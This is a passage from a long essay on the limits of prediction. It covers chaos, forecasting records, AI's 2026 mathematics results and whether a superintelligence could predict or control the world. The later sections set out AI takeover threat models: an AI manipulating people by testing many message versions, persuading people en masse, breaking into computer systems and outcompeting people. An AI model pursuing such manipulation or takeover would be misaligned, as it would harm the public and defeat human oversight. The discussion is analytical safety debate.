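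To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, many of them chosen because the contest's best algorithm had been badly wrong about the child's grades. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded this. Lola did better than predicted, 3.75 instead of 3.04, perhaps because of help from neighbors and relatives when she was young, which the survey had not asked about. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option on the survey, but their relationship was much worse than that.

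These explanations are plausible, but an interviewer who talks to a family for long enough can probably find a reason for almost any grade. The team tried to limit this by keeping the main interviewer unaware of the predicted and actual grades.

The large number of variables creates learning error. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 and considered only single variables and pairs, an algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Surveying more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error, but it would also increase learning error, because the algorithm would have more to learn from the same number of children. The predictions could then be worse overall.

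Lundberg and colleagues did not measure how much of the error is learning error and how much is irreducible. We therefore can't tell from their work whether a much better algorithm could predict grades far more accurately from the same surveys, or whether even a perfect one would gain little.

### AI's results in mathematics

The answer to a mathematical problem follows from the axioms and the problem statement, not from hidden data, so anyone who reasons well enough can find a proof if one exists. In 2026, AI systems showed how much room there had been for better reasoning.

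djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year, so the new pace was about 16 times as fast.

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a particular function. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below x, and the positions of these zeros determine how large its error can be. In early October OpenAI released a proof that the error is at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the two limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million.

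On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then did much of the technical work and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge published the proof before fully understanding it.

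Other people could still check the proof, which was about 17 million lines long, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks run on servers at the University of Waterloo, all of which finished without errors the day after the announcement. A version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and passed its checks the next day. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean means what mathematicians think it means, but they can do that by reading a few short statements.

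A low success rate is more acceptable when results can be checked quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the October release, which contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. A system that predicted large earthquakes with a 6% success rate would be hard to evaluate, because nobody could separate the good predictions from the bad ones until the predicted time came. In mathematics, a computer can check formal proofs and reject those that fail. Only 42% of the October results had a full Lean proof, so this checking was incomplete. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

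The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 in total, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. A few results took much more computing. Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to find a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

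Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results, which suggests that AI does not mostly try huge numbers of examples until one breaks a conjecture. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

The value of the new theorems is harder to judge. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected people who understood the new ideas to find some eventually.

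### Intelligence, computing and data

Intelligence, computing and data contribute different things to a forecast. Intelligence leads to a better method, computing carries out a method faster or in finer detail, and data provide either new kinds of measurement or more examples. The three are easy to confuse, especially because AI developers use computing to produce intelligence, by training larger models or letting them reason for longer.

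The contributions of intelligence and computing are easier to separate in chess than in weather forecasting. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) describes a neural network that DeepMind trained to evaluate positions without looking ahead, using evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible moves. The network played fast games at grandmaster level but remained weaker than Stockfish, which suggests that good judgment can replace much of the calculation but not all of it.

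rfarell also sorts unanswered questions by what stands in the way. Some need a better idea, some need more resources, and some need information that nobody recorded. Others can be answered only by simulating a process step by step, or depend on what people want and so have no hidden answer to find. Many problems in mathematics belong to the first group, which fits AI's results. Earthquakes may belong to several groups at once, and a researcher often can't tell which obstacle matters most until someone has removed one of them.

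The limits of computing are clearest when a sensor is missing. An island volcano might erupt in 10 months out of every 100, on no regular schedule, with only a distant station that records nothing before an eruption. The best possible forecast would be a 10% chance every month, with a Brier score of 0.09, no matter how much computing was available.

Now suppose someone puts a seismometer on the island. It records swarms of small earthquakes in 15 of the 100 months, and nine of the ten eruptions come in those months. The best forecast becomes 60% in a month with a swarm and about 1% in any other month. The forecaster can work out these probabilities by hand, and the Brier score falls to about 0.046. Computing might then become useful again, if close analysis of the recordings could distinguish the nine swarms that led to eruptions from the six that did not.

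The same distinction explains why AI's success with the Navier–Stokes equations does not let forecasters predict the weather further ahead. The mathematical problem was to determine what the equations allow, and its statement contained everything needed to solve it, whereas a forecaster also has to know the current state of the atmosphere.

### Amodei's account of marginal returns

The marginal return to an input is the benefit of adding a little more of it while holding everything else fixed. For example, an air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) applies this idea to intelligence. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusions. The essay is mainly about how quickly AI could speed up science and medicine, but the limiting factors it lists can be compared with the forecasting record. These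 factors are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

The first factor corresponds closely to the time needed to check an answer. Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for results. Thinking a hundred times faster shortens the project to about six years, and any further speedup saves almost no time. Faster thinking would have helped little at Parkfield, where nearly all the time was spent waiting, but it can help much more in mathematics, where nearly all the time is spent thinking.

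Amodei illustrates the need for data with particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. More intelligence might not help much there, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Earthquake prediction fits this description well, but a forecaster may lack either measurements of the present or examples from the past. The Fragile Families work shows why this distinction matters, since a better algorithm can partly make up for missing examples but not for missing measurements.

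Amodei argues that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only "marginally further ahead" than people and computers can today. For weather this is roughly right if the two-week limit holds, since only three to five days remain to be gained, though five more days of warning would matter a great deal to a city in the path of a storm. The same claim would have been misleading in 1980, when forecasts were much further from that limit.

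The human constraints on the list are mostly laws, habits and ethical limits, such as the rules for clinical trials. These affect what people do with a forecast more than how accurate it is. At Nevado del Ruiz, for example, the forecast did not lead to an evacuation. Physical laws rarely set the limit in these eight fields.

The list of five factors leaves out reflexivity, which makes a trader's extra intelligence lose value as competitors catch up. It is probably missing because cells and molecules do not change their behavior when a biologist publishes a forecast.

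Amodei also suggests signs that a field rewards intelligence. One is that the same few people make discovery after discovery, which points to skill rather than luck. Forecasting world events passes this test, because superforecasters stay accurate across many questions. Most of the market forecasters Cowles studied failed it, and no earthquake predictor has a long record of successes. Another sign is that people could have made a discovery years before they did. Scientists knew about the CRISPR system in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. The Riemann proof may be a similar case, since Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an older argument that had solved a related problem.

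Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in the long run, for example by designing instruments that collect the missing data. For earthquakes, that might mean cheap sensors deep inside many faults. If each of 100 faults had a magnitude 6 earthquake every 25 years on average, the sensors would record about four a year, and seismologists could learn as much in a decade as they would in a thousand years at Parkfield alone.

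## Could a far more intelligent agent predict the future?

Amodei expects even an extremely powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people can. Other writers have expected much more of intelligence. In a passage from 1814 that Heninger and Johnson quote, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyze all of it. For this intelligence, which later writers called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain," and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace thought the human mind would always be infinitely far from it.

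### Inferring a lot from a little

Laplace's demon starts with complete data, which no real agent has. In the modern version of the claim, a superintelligence could make up for missing data by inferring far more than people do from the same observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues for this with a story in *That Alien Message* (2008). The stars begin to flicker once a second, and over seven weeks people on Earth receive about 4.2 million bits. Scientists work out that the bits are a picture of another universe. From a few more pictures they infer its physics, and eventually they outwit the slow-thinking beings who sent them. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people, and might be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

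Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what any agent can infer from data. One bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 fully informative bits can pick out one possibility in a million, and a video contains millions of bits. He considers it a mistake to assume that because a limit exists, it must be close to what people can do.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the computational physicist titotal replies that most of those bits are irrelevant. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Physicists measured this attraction with heavy balls in a sealed apparatus, and confirmed general relativity with precise observations of Mercury and of starlight passing the Sun.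 titotal also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

Yudkowsky's own limit supports this reply, since a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. It is still plausible that people use data inefficiently, and AI's success with old weather records is an example. But if no signal reached the sensors at Parkfield, better inference could not have found a warning in the strain records.

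### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson argue that there are some predictions no intelligence could make, however good its reasoning. By a superintelligence they mean an agent with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument has five steps:

1. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially.
2. Some uncertainty always remains, because instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate, outside forces intrude, and atoms are subject to heat and quantum effects.
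3. Beyond some time, therefore, nobody can reliably predict the details of a chaotic system.
4. An agent that can't predict what will happen can't plan well, so extra intelligence is worth much less.
5. Many things people care about are chaotic, probably including parts of the human brain, so even a superintelligence could not predict or control some human behavior.

The conclusion about chaotic details is well supported. The claims about planning and the brain are much more doubtful, and most of the replies are about them.

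### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, shows how quickly uncertainty can grow in a very simple system. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimeters and at least L = 5 centimeters from the others. Suppose two possible paths toward a disk are parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface is tilted differently by an angle of at least d/R. A reflection doubles that angle, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least

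d × 2L/R = 5d

apart. After N bounces the uncertainty is at least 5^N times what it was at the start. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ meters wide, and 5¹² is about 244 million, so an uncertainty of one atom's width becomes 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, and the forecaster no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Heninger says the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics rules out knowing a pinball's starting position more precisely than an atom's width, but that limit is too strict for such a heavy object. By a rough calculation for an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the principle would allow about ten million times more precision, which would make about ten more bounces predictable. In practice, other disturbances would probably matter first. rfarell cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity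 of people standing near a billiard table makes the paths of ideal balls uncertain after six or seven collisions.

How slowly the number of predictable bounces rises matters more than the exact number. As in the horizon formula for weather, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same small amount, here about 1.4 bounces. Still, a person who can judge the ball's position to within a millimeter can predict only about two bounces, so even in Heninger's example a machine could predict six times as many as a person before reaching the limit.

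### From neurons to behavior

This argument applies to people only if chaos in the brain affects what they do. Heninger and Johnson collected the evidence in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023). Single neurons from several animals can behave chaotically, and so can small networks. In one experiment with guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Neurons that process smell in rabbits fire chaotically until the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, and then settle into a regular pattern.

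The evidence for chaos in whole brains is weaker. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. Not every part of the nervous system is chaotic. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) notes that the heart's 40,000 neurons run so steadily that a transplanted heart can work for a decade or more without outside control.

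If uncertainty did double every half second throughout the brain, it would double 120 times in a minute, and no measurement would let anyone predict the exact state of the neurons a minute later. But people can often predict what a friend will do next week, so the details of neural firing can't always matter to what people do. In one experiment on vision, neurons in the retina responded chaotically when a light flashed more than 15 times a second, yet the people watching just said that the light was flickering.

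Longer recordings also show a mixture of order and chaos. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 20 people. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behavior, with bursts of chaotic activity when the behavior changed. People may therefore be least predictable when they switch from one activity to another. Chaos might even help the brain calculate probabilities, according to a computational analysis described in RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024).

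Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that much human behavior is predictable, and claim only that some of it is not. That claim is probably right. That unpredictability would prevent an AI from simulating a particular person to learn what they will say tomorrow. It provides much less protection against manipulation, because people manipulate one another all the time without such simulations.

### A ceiling and the room beneath it

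One reader of Heninger and Johnson objected on the forum LessWrong that they had combined the question of whether a superintelligence could know everything with the question of whether it could be far more capable than people. The reader imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, and argued that it would be enormously powerful even though it could not predict the weather a year ahead.

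In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) makes a similar reply to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who had argued that limits on prediction also limit intelligence. Sotala agrees that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. People also tend to include only about three causes at a time in their mental simulations, and a computer could handle many more.

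The tournament shows that most people are well below the ceiling, but it can't show how far below it the best forecasters are. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander about the size of that gap, and the forecasting contests have not yet settled it.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) takes the opposite view, that superintelligent machines may be "minimally, if at all, greater" in capability than people. One of its examples is the rule

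xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9,

which produces a chaotic series of numbers. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely extends the forecast from 49 steps to 74, or only about 1.5 times as far. The calculation is sound, but the conclusion relies on defining intelligence as the ability to predict and plan for the future. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are strong evidence against that conclusion, because proving a theorem does not require predicting a chaotic system.

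Small advantages in prediction can also have large effects. The same paper estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. It adds that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

### Predicting averages instead of events

An agent that can't predict single events may still be able to predict how often they happen. Heninger and Johnson agree that this works for simple chaotic systems. In the series above, nobody can predict the hundredth number without an extremely precise starting value, but it will lie between −2 and 2.

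A manipulator often needs to predict only the average response. Suppose a message persuades 2% of the people who read it, and nobody can predict which ones. If a million people read it and decide independently, the number persuaded will nearly always be within 300 of 20,000. An AI could also try many versions of the message and keep the one that worked best.

However, a more intelligent agent does not necessarily have an advantage in predicting averages. Anyone can look up the base rate of large earthquakes, for example. Intelligence helps when an average depends on conditions in a complicated way, as rainfall does in a warming climate.

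Averages can become unpredictable too, because in some chaotic systems the pattern itself changes unpredictably or depends on how the system started. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, the economists Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested six simple forecasting models on 136 long economic series, such as one country's record of a single variable. The models' stated probabilities could be reliable up to 25 years ahead but not 50, according to himaginary (2026), though a reliable forecast can still be too vague to be useful.

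### Plans that don't depend on unpredictable things

Heninger admits that expert pinball players do very well despite the chaos. They trap the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them, and avoid the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that this refutes the link between prediction and skill. The commenter's reasoning was that a good player doesn't let the ball bounce 12 times, so we can't infer how many points a player can score from the 12-bounce limit.

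A robust plan can be far more likely to succeed than a fragile one. A plan with ten steps, each of which works 80% of the time, succeeds 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An agent that makes ten separate attempts at the same goal, each with a 20% chance of success, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A capable agent would look for the second kind of plan. Engineers already do this when they design buildings to survive an earthquake whenever it comes.

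This reply is strong, but it doesn't cover every case. A trader who bets on the date of a crash has to predict that date. Separate attempts may also fail for the same reason, particularly if an opponent learns from the early ones.

An agent can also revise its plans as it goes. Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* (2021) models a decision-maker who adjusts to a changing environment. They find that short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones, because the decision-maker gets a new forecast before each adjustment. The American Economic Association contrasts this decision-maker with a farmer, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather turns bad. Long-range prediction therefore matters most for choices that are hard to reverse.

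### Control instead of prediction

An agent that can act on a system may not need to predict it far ahead. Suppose a camera measures the position of Heninger's pinball to within a tenth of a millimeter, and a magnet can nudge the ball after every bounce. Without nudges, the error grows to more than 6 centimeters after four bounces. With them, it grows to only about half a millimeter before the next correction, so the ball can stay on course indefinitely.

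The LessWrong commenter notes that fast control systems can hold the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor in place, even though the gas is highly unstable. Another of the commenter's examples is a pendulum, which will balance upside down without any forecasting if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. Fast reactions, accurate predictions and strong interventions can partly replace one another, so a machine that reacts much faster than a person might control things that neither could predict.

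In the early days of computer forecasting, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control the weather where it was too unstable to predict. A small push at the right place and time might steer a storm, because chaos would amplify the push. If its effect doubled every two days, it would grow 32-fold in ten days. But errors in measuring the atmosphere would grow just as fast. Unless those errors were small compared with the push, nobody could tell whether the push would move the storm toward a city or away from it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that controlling the weather would require new adjustments every day.

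Control has worked on small earthquakes. Between 1969 and 1973, USGS scientists experimented at Rangely, an oil field in Colorado where water injection had been causing earthquakes. A fault slips when

τ > μ(σ − p),

where τ is the stress pushing its two sides past each other, σ is the stress pressing them together, μ is the friction between them, and p is the pressure of the fluid in the rock. Pumping water in raises p, which makes slip easier. The scientists calculated the pressure at which the fault should start to slip. Earthquakes near the wells became frequent above roughly that pressure and nearly stopped below it. The scientists had switched the earthquakes on and off without predicting the time of any one of them.

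The method would be hard to use on a large fault. An earthquake's energy rises about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so releasing the energy of one magnitude 7 earthquake would take about 32,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4, or nearly one a day for a century. If large earthquakes start like small ones, nobody could guarantee that each triggered earthquake would stay small. Pumping fluid out is safer, but it helps only where wells can reach the fault and lower the pressure enough.

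Controlling people also has limits. AI Impacts argues that an agent controlling a chaotic system has to make corrections of the same kind as the disturbances, faster than errors grow. Controlling a brain completely might therefore require tiny adjustments inside it more than once a second. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay added that opponents who keep correcting course could cancel out a small intervention, even if they were much less intelligent than the agent.

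### Does intelligence help with long-range plans?

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used the limits of prediction to argue, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that AI will not take control from people. They say that to take over, an AI would have to outcompete people who have powerful AI tools of their own, and that its advantage would have to come from long-range strategy. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they don't claim that people will match AI at most tasks.

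They think that advantage would be small, because good and bad forecasters perform more alike the further ahead they predict. In weather forecasting, for example, a forecaster whose starting errors are a quarter as large can predict about four days further ahead with the same accuracy. That helps a lot with a forecast ten days ahead, but not with one 40 days ahead, when both forecasters can only give the seasonal average.

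Barak and Edelman argue that if raw intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, leaders would score higher than they do on a Swedish army entrance test. Among the men who took it, doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while chief executives of large companies averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. But the average for chief executives rose from 5.8 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at those with at least 250, which suggests that intelligence does help. AI Impacts adds that companies may trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. The scores only measure differences among people, so they provide little evidence about an agent far outside the human range.

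Barak and Edelman also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. If an AI receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, the AI earns a reward in about 37% of 100-step attempts but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts. This is a real difficulty, but AI agents have become much better at long tasks since 2022, so it was not a fixed barrier.

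Readers of the essay also objected that an AI needs only one good enough long-range strategy. They doubted the division between short-range and long-range jobs too, since scientists may follow a research program for decades, while many executives concentrate on the next quarter's profits.

If frequent short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones, as Millner and Heyen's result suggests, Barak and Edelman are right that most of AI's power will come from short tasks. But an AI could also gain a lasting advantage by doing short tasks slightly better. A company that grew 1% a week faster than a rival of equal size would be about 13 times as large as the rival after five years. People with good AI tools might keep up, as Barak and Edelman expect, unless waiting for human decisions slowed them down. The outcome would then depend on how much those decisions contribute, which chaos theory can't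 determine.

### Which arguments about AI depend on long-range prediction

AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. Chaos makes that plan absurd, but AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on such a plan. Other arguments about powerful AI vary in how much foresight they require.

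| Argument about powerful AI | Does it need detailed long-range prediction? |
|---|---|
| One remark sets off a planned chain of events that gives an AI control | Yes, at every link in the chain |
| An AI simulates a particular person to find words that will control them for years | Yes, and chaos in the brain probably prevents it |
| An AI wins through a fixed strategy that takes decades to pay off | Yes, unless it can revise the strategy |
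| An AI persuades large numbers of people | No, averages and repeated trials are enough |
| An AI breaks into computer systems | No, it learns quickly whether an attempt worked |
| An AI speeds up science or the development of better AI | No, though it may have to wait for experiments |
| Many fast AI systems outcompete people at ordinary work | No, the advantage comes from speed, cost and numbers |

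An argument that doesn't depend on long-range prediction can still be wrong for other reasons. Barak and Edelman, for example, think an AI that improves itself may soon run short of computing power, because there is a limit to what better software can achieve on the same machines. The point titotal makes about missing observations applies to science, where an AI will usually have to test a new drug to learn how it affects the body.

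## Predicting where AI itself will stop improving

Seismologists have failed to predict earthquakes for more than a century, and many people conclude that no intelligence ever could. Critics of AI have often reasoned the same way, arguing that machines would never do something because they had not done it yet. Several well-known claims of this kind turned out wrong, but so did many confident forecasts that machines would soon match people.

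### What a long failure is evidence of

Suppose a problem is either impossible or hard, and researchers have a 2% chance of solving a hard one each year. Fifty years of failure are certain if the problem is impossible and 36% likely if it is hard (0.98^50). Those failures multiply the odds that the problem is impossible by about 2.7, which raises a starting probability of 50% to about 73%. This is some evidence of impossibility, but it becomes much weaker when researchers get new tools, because failures with the old tools are a poor guide to the chances with the new ones.

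Protein structure prediction is a good example. Biochemists had known since the early 1970s that the order of a protein's amino acids could determine its shape, but for almost fifty years nobody could reliably work out the shape from the order. Since 1994, a contest held every two years has asked teams to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best teams scored about 40 out of 100 or lower from 2006 to 2016. After ten years of flat scores, an observer in 2016 could easily have concluded that scores would not rise much above 40. AlphaFold scored about 59 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

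Other problems took much longer to settle. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, went unproved for 167 years until Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. For more than 2,000 years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 the mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that a property of π makes this impossible. These failures did reflect a real limit, but mathematicians know that from Lindemann's proof, not from how long people had failed.

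These cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often long failures end in success, but they do show that a claimed limit needs an identified reason why nobody can do better. In weather forecasting, the reason is that small errors grow, and meteorologists can measure that growth in their models. For earthquakes, the leading candidate is that large ones start like small ones. The matching first waves of large and small earthquakes off Japan and the missing strain signal at Parkfield support this, and they are better evidence of a limit than all the failed predictions.

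The mechanism also has to apply to every method. A protein has far too many possible shapes for a computer to try one by one, but AlphaFold predicts the shape without doing that.

### Declared limits on AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965, and again in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, that human expertise depends on intuition and bodily experience that nobody can write down as rules. A chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, and another beat the world champion in 1997. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not be enough for ordinary language or vision, but neural networks avoided the problem by learning from examples.

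The British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for a government funding council in 1973, and British funding for AI fell sharply afterward. He blamed the field's poor results on "combinatorial explosion." A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ten moves ahead means considering nearly 3 quadrillion sequences (35^10). Modern programs still face that many possible sequences, but they judge which moves are promising and ignore most of the rest. Lighthill had identified a limit on exhaustive search, much like the one for protein shapes.

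In the March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger neural networks would not reason reliably unless developers combined them with explicit symbols and rules. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and by 2026 systems built on deep learning were proving famous theorems. Marcus can reply that language models still make things up, and that many now run code and use proof checkers, which work with symbols. The title named no task or date, so both sides can claim to have been right. A later remark by Marcus is easier to judge. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, foresaw AI's advances in mathematics in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy."

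ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The foundation had not presented the March scores as a limit on AI, and a forecast that treated them as one would have been wrong within eight months.

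Some people have checked their own claims about AI's limits. In 2023 Jessica Taylor wrote a puzzle about repeated words and predicted that even if AI could solve it by 2025, it would probably still fail on something similar that people find easy. Taylor later marked this prediction false, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In 2025 de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. De Neufville withdrew that objection in August 2026, after language models had solved open problems in mathematics.

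People remember the predicted limits that AI passed better than the ones that held, so this list doesn't give a failure rate for such claims. But Dreyfus and Lighthill both wrongly assumed that an obstacle for the methods of their time would be an obstacle for any machine.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters who gave probabilities also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also expected lower scores than AI achieved on three written tests. Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters gave an average probability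 of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

Rapid progress in language models caused all four mistakes, so they were not independent. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). This miss alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. But in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median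 date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

Some low forecasts depended on the rules of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives AI a 2% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027 and a 40% chance by 2030. The question required approval from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. A solution announced in September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the 2% forecast will probably score very well even though AI solved the problem in time. A Metaculus (2024) question also has restrictive rules, requiring an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed paper. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035.

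Todd lists other misses from the previous 18 months, including some of Todd's own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
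| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

AI performance came close to one year-end forecast while the forecasting survey was still open. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

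Todd blames two errors for the low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd expected it to fall partway back to the older trend. Todd also underrated small gains on tests where scores were still very low. If the odds of solving a typical problem double every six months, a score of 2% rises to only 4% after six months but reaches 57% after three years. A forecaster who adds two percentage points every six months would expect 14% after three years.

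### Forecasts that were right or too high

Some experts told Alexander that forecasting AI poses no special problem, and some of the record supports them. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on a test of machine-learning research. They were too low on cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 81% actual). They forecast $16 billion in revenue for three leading companies, whose actual annualized revenue was $30.4 billion.

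These people had an easier task than the tournament's forecasters because they were predicting only one year ahead. They had also volunteered through an AI newsletter, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* covers a longer period. It reviews a six-year-old survey in which 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, and judges the overall result "just right."

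Overestimates are common too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023, as the website Boys Who Cried AI notes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit and four misses among five settled forecasts. The misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the Ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

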